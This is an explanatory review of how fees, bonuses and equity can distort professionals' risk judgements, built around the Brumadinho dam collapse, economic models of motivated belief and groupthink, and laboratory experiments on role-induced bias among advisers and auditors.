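# How Pay and Equity Affect Professionals' Judgements of Risk

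## What it means for pay to distort a judgement of risk

Many people who assess risk for a living are paid by someone who benefits when they judge the risk to be low. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and drug makers fund many of the trials that test whether their drugs are safe. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers have long studied whether and how such arrangements affect people's judgement. The question now also arises in artificial intelligence, where some safety researchers, who study the dangers of AI systems, work for and own shares in the companies that build those systems.

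On 25 January 2019, a dam made of waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near the town of Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD, through its Brazilian business, had certified the dam as stable. The BBC's *Brazil dam*, an investigation from six months after the collapse, reported that TÜV SÜD also held contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site. One was for work on liquefaction, in which solid waste starts to move like a liquid. In May 2018, a member of TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil wrote to colleagues that "everything points that it won't pass". In the following months, the company's analyses put the dam below the official safety level. Investigators told the BBC that the staff got round this by attaching conditions to the certificate, such as a ban on explosions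 around the site, which would be hard to enforce in a mining district.

Why they signed is still disputed. The BBC found some evidence that inspectors worried about losing Vale's contracts, and two other firms had refused to certify the dam and lost the work. Mining.com reported in *Brazil's Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam* that one TÜV SÜD engineer told federal police Vale had "pressured" him to sign. Vale replied that the engineer was implicating himself. The SEC (2022), the US regulator of share markets, alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. The SEC announced a settlement in *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Vale neither admitted nor denied the claims, and the regulator agreed not to oppose dismissal of those that alleged fraudulent or reckless intent.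 Sarah Knauth (2026) reported in *Unfall* that a civil court in Munich was still hearing engineers as witnesses in December 2026, in a suit by about 1,500 claimants for more than €600 million. TÜV SÜD denies liability and says its declarations complied with the Brazilian law of the time.

If the fee did make a difference at Brumadinho, it could have changed what the engineers believed about the dam, or only what they wrote, or how thoroughly they checked, or which firm got the job. These faults call for different remedies.

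A person's private estimate is what they believe the risk to be, and their reported assessment is what they state in a rating, report, vote or sign-off. At Brumadinho the two seem to have differed, since TÜV SÜD staff told one another that the dam would fail the analysis and the company then certified it. But some of the evidence is also consistent with engineers believing their results. In March 2019 TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, and that the calculations had rested on "optimistic choices of parameters". An engineer who chose optimistic parameters and then trusted the passing result would have signed sincerely.

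The engineers' stake is the money they stood to gain or lose from the verdict. When a stake is at odds with the duty to judge impartially, the person has a conflict of interest. In medicine, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies book, defines such a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a "secondary interest", such as money, promotion or recognition, will unduly influence a judgement about a "primary interest", such as a patient's welfare. By this definition, an inspector can have a conflict of interest even if it does not affect the inspector's judgement. The chapter also explains that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other motives, and that it is not necessarily more corrupting.

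### Four routes to a lower reported risk

Pay can change what a professional actually believes about a risk. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when someone weighs evidence to reach a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. The engineer treats a bad soil sample as a fluke and a good one as typical. Their private estimate of the risk falls, and they report the lower estimate in good faith. Theorists have formally modelled how this can happen even to people who care about the truth.

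Strategic reporting changes what people report but not what they believe. For example, an engineer who thinks the risk is 10 percent knowingly writes 2 percent. Prosecutors look for this, and it tends to leave evidence in emails. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) doubt the assumption in traditional economic models that people can argue one side when their role demands it and still judge impartially when they have more to gain from it. After someone has argued a case, the arguments for it come to mind more easily, and they may adjust their beliefs to avoid feeling like a hypocrite. If so, someone who knowingly understates a risk may come to believe the lower figure.

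Pay can also distort a judgement by leading an honest assessor to look less hard. Say one dam in ten has a hidden weakness, and an expensive drilling test always finds it. An inspector who drills will put the chance of a weakness at 100 percent for the weak dam and zero for the other nine. An inspector who skips the drilling can honestly put it at 10 percent for all ten. The average is the same, but the estimate for the weak dam has dropped from 100 percent to 10, and the inspector could truthfully report "no weakness found". Effort that depends on the result does more damage. Suppose an unsafe dam has a 20 percent chance of passing any single analysis by luck. An inspector who accepts a pass at once, but repeats a failed analysis up to two more times, will pass that dam about 49 percent of the time even if each analysis is competent (1 − 0.8³, if the three results are independent).

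Selection can lower the staff's average estimate of a risk without changing anyone's judgement. If ten candidates for a job put the risk of the employer's product at 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 percent, their average is 11 percent. If those at 12 percent or above decline the job, the five who accept average 6 percent, even though nobody changed their mind, slanted a report or skimped on the work. A survey comparing the staff with the five who declined would find averages of 6 and 16 percent, and the ten-point gap could easily be mistaken for an effect of the salary on people's judgement.

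Higher pay can bring a workforce's views closer to outside opinion. If the employer raises its offer until the candidates at 12 and 14 percent also accept, the staff average rises to 8 percent. However, the new hires now have a financial reason to keep quiet. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since some people take safety jobs because the danger worries them. It continues after hiring, when worried employees resign or the employer pushes them out. Clients also select the firms they use. Two firms refused to certify the Brumadinho dam and a third certified it, which is what one would expect if Vale had kept asking until a firm agreed, whatever the third firm's engineers believed.

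### How the form of pay ties income to the judgement

A fixed salary is least tied to the verdict. A salaried engineer gets the same amount this month whatever they conclude, and the pressure comes from wanting to keep the job or win promotion. A bonus ties income to a target, so its effect depends on the target. Someone who finds a reason to delay loses a bonus for launching on schedule but gains one for finding defects. A volume incentive rises with the number of approvals, whatever happens afterwards. An inspector paid $500 per certificate earns nothing for a refusal and loses no pay if a certified structure fails five years later.

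Outside consultants have a further tie, the hope of more work. Moore and colleagues built it into an experiment in which volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company:

- Some advisers got a flat $9.
- Others got $3 plus 50 cents for each million dollars of the sale price, if they worked for the seller, or for each million below $30 million, if they worked for the buyer. On a sale at $20 million the seller's adviser would collect $13 and the buyer's adviser $8.
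- The rest got $3, and after the negotiation the client could award them anything from nothing to $10 in "future business".

The last arrangement is the closest to TÜV SÜD's position with Vale. The flat fee is there for comparison. Advisers paid a flat $9 gained nothing by leaning towards the client, but they did so anyway. The cause is an affiliation effect, a shift towards the side one works for even when pay does not depend on the answer.

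Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares. A safety researcher with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a warning lowers the share price by 5 percent. The same shares also give the researcher a reason to want accidents prevented, because an accident would probably cost the company more than a warning. That incentive is weaker when other people bear the harm, because the share price reflects their losses only to the extent that the company pays for them, and it cannot fall below zero.

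Options have a more lopsided payoff than shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $50. It is worth $40 if the market price reaches $90, and nothing if the price ends below $50. If a cautious plan leaves the share at $60 for certain and a bold one leaves it at $90 or $30 with equal chances, the share is worth $60 on average under both plans. But the option is worth $10 under the cautious plan and $20 on average under the bold one, because its holder shares in the gains and loses nothing more however far the price falls below $50.

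Vesting is the schedule by which promised equity becomes the employee's own. Someone with a $1.2 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $900,000 by leaving after the first year. Employees therefore stand to lose money by resigning, or by doing anything that might get them fired, even when a warning would not affect the share price. Vesting weakens selection by retaining worried people who would otherwise quit, but it strengthens the case for strategic reporting by raising the cost of a dispute with the employer.

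### What evidence can tell the routes apart

If staff at a company report lower risks than outsiders do, any of the four routes could explain the difference. The cleanest way to rule out selection is to assign the stakes at random. When people are randomly assigned to work for the buyer or the seller, the two groups hold the same views on average beforehand, so a later difference must come from the assignment. But random assignment alone doesn't show whether people changed what they believe or only what they report.

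To test whether advisers believe their own slanted judgements, researchers ask for a second, private answer and pay for accuracy. After the public reports, Moore and colleagues had each adviser send a confidential valuation to the experimenter. Advisers earned $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the figure from a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance. An adviser who had knowingly slanted the public report therefore had a reason to drop the slant. If it remained, that is evidence that the adviser believed it, though $3 is a small incentive to reconsider. The method also requires a standard for judging accuracy. A panel could estimate the value of a company, but nobody can say this year what the true chance is that a particular dam will fail next year, and the chance is even harder to establish for dangers without precedent.

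How people invest their own money can help show whether they believe what they say about risk. A lender who publicly calls home loans safe while selling every investment that depends on them is reporting strategically. One who keeps those investments and loses money when they fail probably believed the claim. Investment records cover working professionals and sums that matter to them, which laboratory studies rarely do. But they show little about where a belief came from, because someone whose pay slowly persuaded them there was no danger will invest the same way as someone who took the job because they already saw none. Keeping an investment is also weaker evidence of belief than buying one, because some holders cannot sell, such as employees whose shares have not vested.

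| Route | Private estimate | Appears when stakes go out by lot? | Private answer when accuracy pays | Own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change | Falls | Yes | Stays low | Follows the low estimate |
| Strategic reporting | Unchanged | Yes | Returns to the honest figure | Moves out of danger |
| Looking less hard | Misses what a search would have found | Yes, if there is anything to search | Stays low, unless the reward pays for a proper search | Follows the low estimate |
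| Selection | Low from the start | No | Stays low | Follows the low estimate |

The last two columns are almost the same for looking less hard and for belief change. To tell them apart, a researcher has to observe which tests people run, how long they spend and when they stop.

### A biased judgement can be right

Bias here means the difference between the judgement a person gives and the one they would have given without the stake. Error is the difference between the judgement and the facts. Suppose an engineer would have put a risk at 8 percent but says 3 percent because of a bonus, and the true figure is 3 percent. The judgement is biased but correct. An unpaid panel that puts the same risk at 20 percent does not have this bias, but it is wrong by 17 percentage points. Selection can also favour people who are right, as it does in the example of the ten candidates if the true risk is 6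 percent.

It follows that an assessment is not wrong just because the assessor had a stake, or right just because the outcome was good. A dam with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 90 percent chance of standing for ten years, and a dam with a 5 percent chance of failing each year still has a 60 percent chance. A decade without a collapse therefore does little to show whether an inspector judged the risk correctly. Some professionals ask others to judge their decisions and ignore their finances. The National Academies responded that most of the people affected by a decision cannot check it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Asking about motives instead works no better, because outsiders can seldom establish them and a serious attempt would be intrusive.

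Comparing many people reveals more about distortion than examining any one of them. In the company-sale experiment, both sides' advisers read the same information. If advisers are assigned to sides at random, and the sellers' advisers then privately value the company higher than the buyers' advisers do, the role has biased at least one group. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require knowing what the company is worth.

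## Theories of why a paid person might see less danger

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled a worker who can choose between a safe industry and a hazardous one that pays more. They drew on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with something they have done. A worker who thinks "I am sensible" and "I took a job that may maim me" can ease the discomfort by deciding that the job is safe. In Brunnermeier and Parker's summary of the model (*Optimal Expectations*, 2005), the worker judges the hazards correctly in the first period and foresees that this judgement will change. In the second period, the worker plays down the danger and may then not invest in safety equipment.

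Suppose a mask costs a worker $100 a year and prevents an injury that would cost them $10,000. If the true risk is 3 percent a year, the mask saves $300 a year on average. The worker will buy it as long as they believe the risk is above 1 percent, so they lose nothing by lowering their estimate to 1.5 percent. If they lower it to 0.5 percent, they will go without the mask, at an average net loss of $200 a year. They will lower it that far only if the extra peace of mind is worth more than $200 a year to them. For a paid inspector, the equivalent of going without the mask is skipping an extra test that no longer seems necessary.

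The model implies that perceived risk falls after people take the job. Studies of workers support this only in part. In a survey of 496 workers described in the job safety entry of Econlib, an online economics library, 24 percent of those in the industries with the fewest injuries called their jobs dangerous. In the most hazardous industries, such as logging and meat products, 100 percent did. So workers were not generally in denial about the danger, though they may still have underestimated it. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* describes the opposite process, in which workers accept jobs whose risks they only partly understand, learn about them from experience, and quit if the wage doesn't compensate for what they discover. If so, perceived risk rises with time in the job, and the people who stay are a selected group.

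Familiarity complicates both accounts. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005) report in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* that construction workers tend to underestimate the risks of their routine tasks and overestimate those of tasks they seldom perform. Someone who has done a task many times without harm may come to think it safe, whether or not they want to.

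### A wanted conclusion needs a justification

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and they do not adopt it if they cannot find enough. They do not notice that this search is biased and that they would have found different facts had they wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity". People often accept a conclusion they dislike if the arguments for it are strong enough.

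Pay should therefore distort judgement most where the evidence is ambiguous. If a building code sets a maximum length for a crack in a steel beam, an inspector has little room for interpretation. But the strength of wet mine waste depends on many uncertain parameters, and an engineer can defend a favourable choice for each. The optimistic parameters at Brumadinho fit Kunda's account, though they could also have been slanted deliberately.

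Expertise may not do much to prevent self-serving judgements, since an expert has more arguments to justify them with. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016), a review of the economics of motivated beliefs, cites studies that tested people's numeracy and reflective thinking. The highest scorers were less prone than others to self-serving rationalisation on neutral questions, but more prone to it on climate change and gun control. Those studies concern political loyalty, so applying their findings to money is a guess.

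Psychologists in the 1970s objected to this whole line of research on the grounds that people may reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed. An engineer who has seen fifty tests pass has some reason to treat a failure on the fifty-first as a fluke, with or without a bonus. A study that only compares insiders with outsiders cannot rule out this explanation, because insiders have usually seen different evidence.

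Kunda also reviewed experiments in which researchers gave participants more reason to avoid a wrong answer without making any particular answer more attractive. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and on ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, telling participants to expect this had an effect only if they heard it before they saw the evidence, and not if they heard it between seeing the evidence and giving their judgement. The motive to be accurate did not reduce some biases, and in one study it led people to give more weight to irrelevant information. The participants in these experiments had no reason to prefer one answer, whereas a paid assessor often has both a duty to be accurate and a preferred result.

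Bénabou and Tirole describe several ways in which people protect a belief they value. They can avoid information, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they refuse a free and accurate test. The equivalent for a professional would be deciding not to run an analysis. People can also receive bad news but not fully take it in. In one study that Bénabou and Tirole cite, students guessed the average earnings of graduates in different subjects, then learnt the true figures and revised their forecasts of their own pay. Those who had guessed $1,000 too low raised their own forecast by $347, while those who had guessed $1,000 too high lowered it by only $159. Finally, people can act as if all were well and take their own behaviour as proof, like a patient who pushes through symptoms to show that nothing is wrong.

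### Optimism is pleasant now and costly later

Brunnermeier and Parker explain why a person would hold a wrong belief even though wrong beliefs lead to bad decisions. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes the present more pleasant. It also makes the future worse, because people act on what they believe. They cannot enjoy the hope of being rich while saving as if they expected to be poor. In the simplest example, all consumption comes in a second period. A person's well-being is the average of the satisfaction they look forward to during the first period and the satisfaction they should expect given the true odds. The best belief is the one that makes this average as high as possible.

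The authors treat this as an unconscious process rather than a calculation. They suggest that people start out optimistic and think harder about a question when more depends on it. They also assume that people understand how the world works and misjudge only the probabilities. Under this assumption, people can believe that a real danger will never happen, but not that they will win a lottery without a ticket.

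A simplified version of this trade-off, made up for illustration, shows how the size of the stake enters. A person owns shares worth W, which they will lose if a certain danger is real. The true risk is p, and the person picks a belief q to maximise

sW(1 − q) − (k/2)(p − q)²

The first part is the pleasure of expecting to keep the shares, where s is the weight the person puts on pleasant anticipation. The second is the cost of acting on a mistaken belief, where k sets how expensive errors are. Lowering q a little adds pleasure at the rate sW and adds cost at the rate k(p − q). The person stops where the two rates are equal, which gives

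q = p − sW/k

Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, the shares are worth $400,000 (W), s is 0.1 and k is $1 million. Then sW/k is 0.04, and the person settles on a risk estimate of 6 percent.

| Belief about a 10 percent risk | Value of pleasant anticipation gained | Cost of error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | $400 | $50 | $350 |
| 6 percent | $1,600 | $800 | $800 |
| 2 percent | $3,200 | $3,200 | $0 |

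Brunnermeier and Parker show that anyone who gets some pleasure from anticipation is better off being at least slightly optimistic. Near the accurate belief, the gain from optimism grows in proportion to the distortion, while the harm from worse decisions grows with its square, so a small enough distortion does more good than harm.

If the shares double in value to $800,000 and nothing else changes, the belief falls to 2 percent. At $1 million it reaches zero. The theory predicts that a larger stake produces a larger bias. Bénabou and Tirole derive a similar prediction, which they call "stakes-dependent beliefs", for people who get bad news about an asset they hold and cannot easily sell. Unvested equity is such an asset. They add that people who have convinced themselves that the asset is valuable will want to invest more in it, which gives them more to protect.

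An experiment would support the dose-response prediction if people randomly given larger stakes were more optimistic in private, even when they were paid for accuracy. Paying for accuracy raises k, so a large payment should shrink the bias. If people with $10 at stake and people with $1,000 at stake show the same bias, the formula is wrong, at least for sums of that size. The formula already fails to explain why Moore and colleagues' flat-fee advisers leaned towards their clients, unless W includes things other than money, such as loyalty.

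Professionals who are already optimistic about a company may also choose to hold more of its shares, so the best evidence would come from people whose stakes changed for reasons they did not control. For example, two employees might have joined a year apart on the same terms but hold shares of very different value because the price jumped in between. If the richer one judges the company's risks to be lower, and the two didn't differ before the jump, that would support the theory.

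A rival model makes the same prediction about stakes without any weighing of costs. In Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, what people want shifts their beliefs directly:

ln(believed odds of safety) = ln(undistorted odds of safety) + ψ × (payoff if safe − payoff if not)

The number ψ is positive for optimists and negative for pessimists. Suppose ψ is such that a $400,000 stake again lowers a person's estimate of a risk from 10 percent to 6 percent. Doubling the stake then lowers the estimate to about 3.5 percent and tripling it to about 2.1 percent, but no stake lowers it to zero. Information limits the distortion. The same $400,000 stake lowers the estimate to about 36 percent for someone who would otherwise say 50 percent, and to about 0.6 percent for someone who has good grounds for saying 1 percent.

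The models disagree about whether people become less biased when a decision or reward depends on their accuracy. Mayraz gives the example of a couple deciding whether to hire a tent for their wedding reception. If people weigh the pleasure of optimism against the harm of a bad decision, the couple should be realistic about rain while they can still hire a tent, and become optimistic once the matter is settled. In Mayraz's model, they are equally biased before and after. An inspector who weighed optimism against its harm would be most accurate just before signing and would grow more confident afterwards. In Mayraz's model, the inspector would be biased throughout, and a bonus for accuracy would not help if it was the same whatever the correct answer turned out to be.

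### When denial spreads among colleagues

Most people who assess risk for an employer work with others who have the same employer, and often the same kind of shares. The economist Roland Bénabou (2008), in *Groupthink*, asked when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to the next. The members of a group get the same news about a joint project. Each can face bad news or explain it away, then decides whether to go on working on the project, and spends some time looking forward to the result with hope or dread. What each person finally receives is

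value of the project × (a × own effort + (1 − a) × average effort of the others)

where a is the part of the outcome that depends on the person's own effort. Bénabou deliberately leaves out other reasons for people to think alike. Nobody has private information that others could learn from, and nobody's work becomes more useful because others are working.

In an invented example of the mechanism, a team of engineers thinks before testing that there is an 80 percent chance their project is sound. If everyone works on it, each engineer will gain $1 million in shares if the project is sound and lose $1 million if it is unsound. If everyone stops, nobody gains or loses. A fifth of each engineer's outcome depends on their own work and the rest on their colleagues'. Then a test shows that the project is unsound.

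1. Suppose the colleagues accept the result and stop. An engineer who also accepts it can expect to end up with nothing, which is disappointing but bearable. An engineer who explained the result away would look forward to $1 million. The hope to be gained from denial is worth $1 million.
2. Suppose instead that the colleagues ignore the result and carry on. An engineer who accepts it now expects to lose $800,000 through other people's work and cannot prevent it.
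3. An engineer who joins in the denial escapes that prospect. People who always suppress bad news can't take much comfort from its absence, so this engineer goes back to the original 80 percent and expects $600,000 on average. The gap between expecting to lose $800,000 and expecting to gain $600,000 is $1.4 million.

The colleagues' denial makes denial more tempting for the engineer. Whether the engineer gives in depends on how much hope and dread matter to him or her, and on how much there is to lose by working on a doomed project. For some values of these factors, the same group can settle into either facing facts or denial, because each person finds it easiest to do what the others are doing.

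Changing one number in the example makes denial self-limiting. Suppose the unsound project would still earn each engineer $200,000 if everyone worked on it, though that is too little to make the work worthwhile for any one of them. If the colleagues carry on, an engineer who faces the truth can expect $160,000 from their efforts. Denial would raise this to $840,000, a gain of $680,000, compared with $1 million if the colleagues had stopped. Other people's denial makes the truth easier to live with, so each engineer gains less from denying it. Bénabou compares this case to a sports team, where one player's excessive confidence helps the others.

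Bénabou gives a formal condition for a group to be able to settle either way. Write h for the chance that the project is good before the news arrives, G for its value if good and B for its value if bad. The condition is

(1 − h)(G − B) < (1 − a)(−B)

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000, and the right side is 0.8 × $1 million, or $800,000, so the condition holds. If 70 percent of each engineer's outcome depended on their own work, the right side would drop to $300,000 and the group could no longer settle into either pattern. People who largely control their own results have less reason to ignore other people's mistakes.

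In Bénabou's model, collective denial is more likely when members have a larger stake in the group's result and fewer ways to leave. Bénabou says specialised skills, professional reputations and company pension plans tie people to a group, and unvested equity plainly does too. Bonuses have a similar effect when they all depend on the same uncertain market. Bénabou and Tirole add that denial is more likely when the bad outcome is rare but disastrous.

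The model also predicts that denial will spread downwards. Staff can lose their jobs because of a deluded manager, while a manager suffers little harm if staff work too hard on a bad project. The staff therefore have more reason to adopt the manager's view than the manager has to adopt theirs. Bénabou opens the paper with Richard Feynman's remark that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ran from 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The example shows optimism among managers, but it fits this prediction badly because the engineers had evidently not taken their beliefs from management.

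### Accurate beliefs and bad incentives

In agency theory, the standard economic account, people who act on behalf of others see the danger clearly and take the risk because someone else will bear most of the loss. One reason the loss falls on others is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners cannot lose more than they have put in. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a plan with a 95 percent chance of earning $20 million and a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Counting everyone's losses, the plan loses $31 million on average. The owners can lose at most their $100 million, so on average they gain $19 million from success, lose $5 million from disaster, and come out $14 million ahead. An employee who owns one share in every thousand comes out $14,000 ahead on average, even if they know that the risk is 5 percent.

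Stock options strengthen the incentive to take risks, because the holder gains if the share price rises but is shielded from much of the loss if it falls. An assessor paid in options has a reason to approve a risky plan, and may report a low risk to get it through while privately believing the risk is high. Under motivated reasoning, the assessor would believe the low estimate. Both effects can grow with the stake, so a fall in reported risk as pay rises fits either theory. Private answers, or how the assessor invests ordinary savings, might show what the assessor believes. Keeping the options is weak evidence of that belief, since they can be worth holding because the plan is risky.

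Bénabou argues that agency theory cannot alone explain corporate disasters. He points to people who lost heavily because they failed to sell or hedge their own investments, which they probably would have done had they seen the danger clearly. He still considers the theory part of the explanation, since he thinks overconfidence and gambling with other people's money usually occur together. Bénabou and Tirole say that how the two reinforce each other is still a subject for research. One possibility is that executives who profit from a gamble have a reason to want to believe it is safe, and that this belief leads them to gamble more.

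### Why a stake might sharpen judgement

Owning part of a company can also give a person a reason to find out what might destroy it. Brunnermeier and Parker write that beliefs tend to be more accurate when people have more to lose from bias. In the illustration above, the stake, W, doubled while the cost of error, k, stayed the same. But a person with twice as much money in a company may also lose twice as much by misjudging it. If k grows in proportion to W, the belief stays at 6 percent however large the stake. If k grows faster than W, quadrupling when W doubles, the belief moves towards the truth, to 8 percent. A dose-response relationship between stake and bias therefore depends on how much of the loss from an error falls on the person who makes it.

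That cost matters only if the person can do something about the danger. A founder who can halt a product or an investor who can sell can use an accurate estimate. A junior employee with unvested shares can do neither, so an accurate belief brings them worry but few better decisions. Bénabou's engineers give in to denial when they are in this position. Ownership also gives no one a financial reason to be accurate about harm that the company will never pay for.

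In Mayraz's model, owning more shares makes even a founder more optimistic that the company is safe, because it widens the gap between the payoff if the company is safe and the payoff if it is not. Mayraz similarly concludes that a harsher sentence can make an optimistic criminal more confident of not being caught, and that this change in belief can outweigh the change in the penalty. By the same reasoning, a rule that made inspectors forfeit their savings after an accident could make them more confident that no accident will happen.

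High pay can also make a job seem more dangerous. Economists since Adam Smith have argued that employers must pay more to fill dangerous jobs. Seabury and colleagues report that researchers have generally found higher pay for jobs with a greater risk of death, but mixed results for lesser injuries. Someone who knows this may suspect that a generous offer means the job is dangerous.

Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019), in *Pill or bill?*, tested whether payment affects how risky people think a trial is. In an online experiment about an imaginary Ebola vaccine trial, they told some participants that volunteers would receive $500 and others that volunteers would receive $10,000. Participants expected about 170 of every 1,000 volunteers to suffer side effects at the lower payment and about 237 at the higher one. As planned, the researchers left out the highest and lowest tenth of answers in each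 group. When they included all 483 participants, they no longer found evidence of an effect. They suspect that many of the extreme answers, such as 0 or 1,000, came from people who weren't taking the task seriously. An earlier experiment by Cryder, London, Volpp and Loewenstein also found that people thought studies were riskier when the payment was larger, but one by Bentley and Thacker found no link.

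Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to professional assessors. Participants in Hoffart and Scheibehenne's experiment judged an offer made to somebody else and gained nothing if the vaccine was safe. The payment also compensated volunteers for a danger to their own bodies. A bank that pays its risk analysts well is usually competing for scarce skills, so its analysts have little reason to take their salaries as a sign that the loans are bad. A new recruit who knows almost nothing about an employer might still draw that conclusion.

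### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Private estimate of the risk | Effect of a larger stake | Strongest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof and Dickens | Falls after the person takes the job | Falls further if there is more to fear | A wrong belief changes few of the person's decisions |
| Kunda | Falls as far as the person can justify | Little more once plausible arguments run out | The evidence is ambiguous |
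| Brunnermeier and Parker | Falls | Falls further, unless the cost of error keeps pace | Errors cost the person little |
| Mayraz | Falls, for an optimist | Falls further, whatever errors cost | The person has little information |
| Bénabou | Follows colleagues and leaders | More denial if colleagues' mistakes do harm | People share one fate and cannot leave |
| Agency theory | Stays accurate | Changes decisions and reports only | Other people bear the losses |
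| Ownership as a reason for accuracy | Moves towards the truth | More accurate | The person can act on the danger and bears the harm |
| Payment as a signal | Rises | Rises with the payment offered | The person knows little else about the job |

The theories differ most about dangers that are unlikely but would ruin the company. Such a danger gives an owner the strongest reason to see it clearly, but it also gives a group whose members are tied to the company the strongest reason to avoid thinking about it. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing people in the same company who own similar amounts of equity, some of whom can stop a project or sell their shares and some of whom can do neither. If ownership helps people judge risk because they can control the outcome, those with control should give more accurate estimates.

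## Laboratory experiments that give people a stake

The best-known laboratory experiments in which researchers assign stakes at random put people on opposite sides of a lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. The economist David Autor describes the design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Two participants, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and had half an hour to agree on a settlement. For every $10,000 in the settlement, the defendant gave the plaintiff $1 of real money. Delay cost both sides legal fees, and if they never agreed, the real judge's award of $30,560 applied. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award, and a guess within $5,000 earned $1.

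Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and guessed the award, just before the negotiation. Pairs who knew their roles from the start made guesses that were further apart, and more of them failed to settle. The settlement rates are better evidence than the guesses, because people who don't yet have a side will naturally agree more closely about the award, while both groups had the same money at stake once they began to bargain. Those who judged the case before they had a side seem to have kept much of that first judgement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and trace the bias to the way people evaluate information selectively.

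Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because how participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the link between knowing one's role and failing to settle.

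In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 98 business students, who played for points towards their grade in a negotiation class. On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants. In pairs whose members first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was only $4,676, which could be due to chance. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. The people who were told expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

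Participants in these experiments had both a side and a financial stake in the outcome, so either could have caused the bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied a classroom exercise in which law students had a side but no fee. The 391 students held short mock hearings of an insider trading case before the US Supreme Court. They were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the accused trader or play the judge. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with under a fifth of the trader's advocates. The judges were in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. In two semesters, half the students were reminded before answering that they were now giving their opinion as neutral observers, but the reminder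 had no detectable effect.

### Auditors and hired advisers

Besides students, Moore and colleagues tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. They gave the auditors five short cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Some read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor who might put money into the company. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 times in 100. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. More experienced auditors answered no differently from newer ones.

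The experiment cannot show which group was biased, because those advising an investor may have been stricter than usual. The effect could also be larger in real audits, because these auditors had no real client to please and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its collapse reflected badly on them.

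The second study looked for the cause using the company sale and its three pay schemes. The 112 participants worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The buyer and seller stated their valuations of the company, and each adviser then endorsed the client's figure or suggested changes. Finally, the advisers gave the confidential valuation, with a $3 reward for coming close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

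The advisers knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their private valuations by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates imply a gap of about $1 million between the two groups, but the actual gap was $7.8 million. Advisers could also bet on their own accuracy, and those who bet were no more accurate than those who declined.

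The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third study, with another 112 people, every adviser received a flat $9, and the advisers again favoured their clients. The study also varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted about their home towns and hobbies. Getting to know the client did not significantly change the bias. Advisers who never met their clients were less biased than the rest, but that difference could have been due to chance. This time the buyers and sellers also gave private valuations, and they too earned money for accuracy.

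| Who gave the private valuation | Seller's side | Buyer's side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers under three pay schemes (second study) | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Advisers on a flat fee (third study) | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million |
| The sellers and buyers themselves (third study) | $18.4 million | $11.0 million | $7.4 million |

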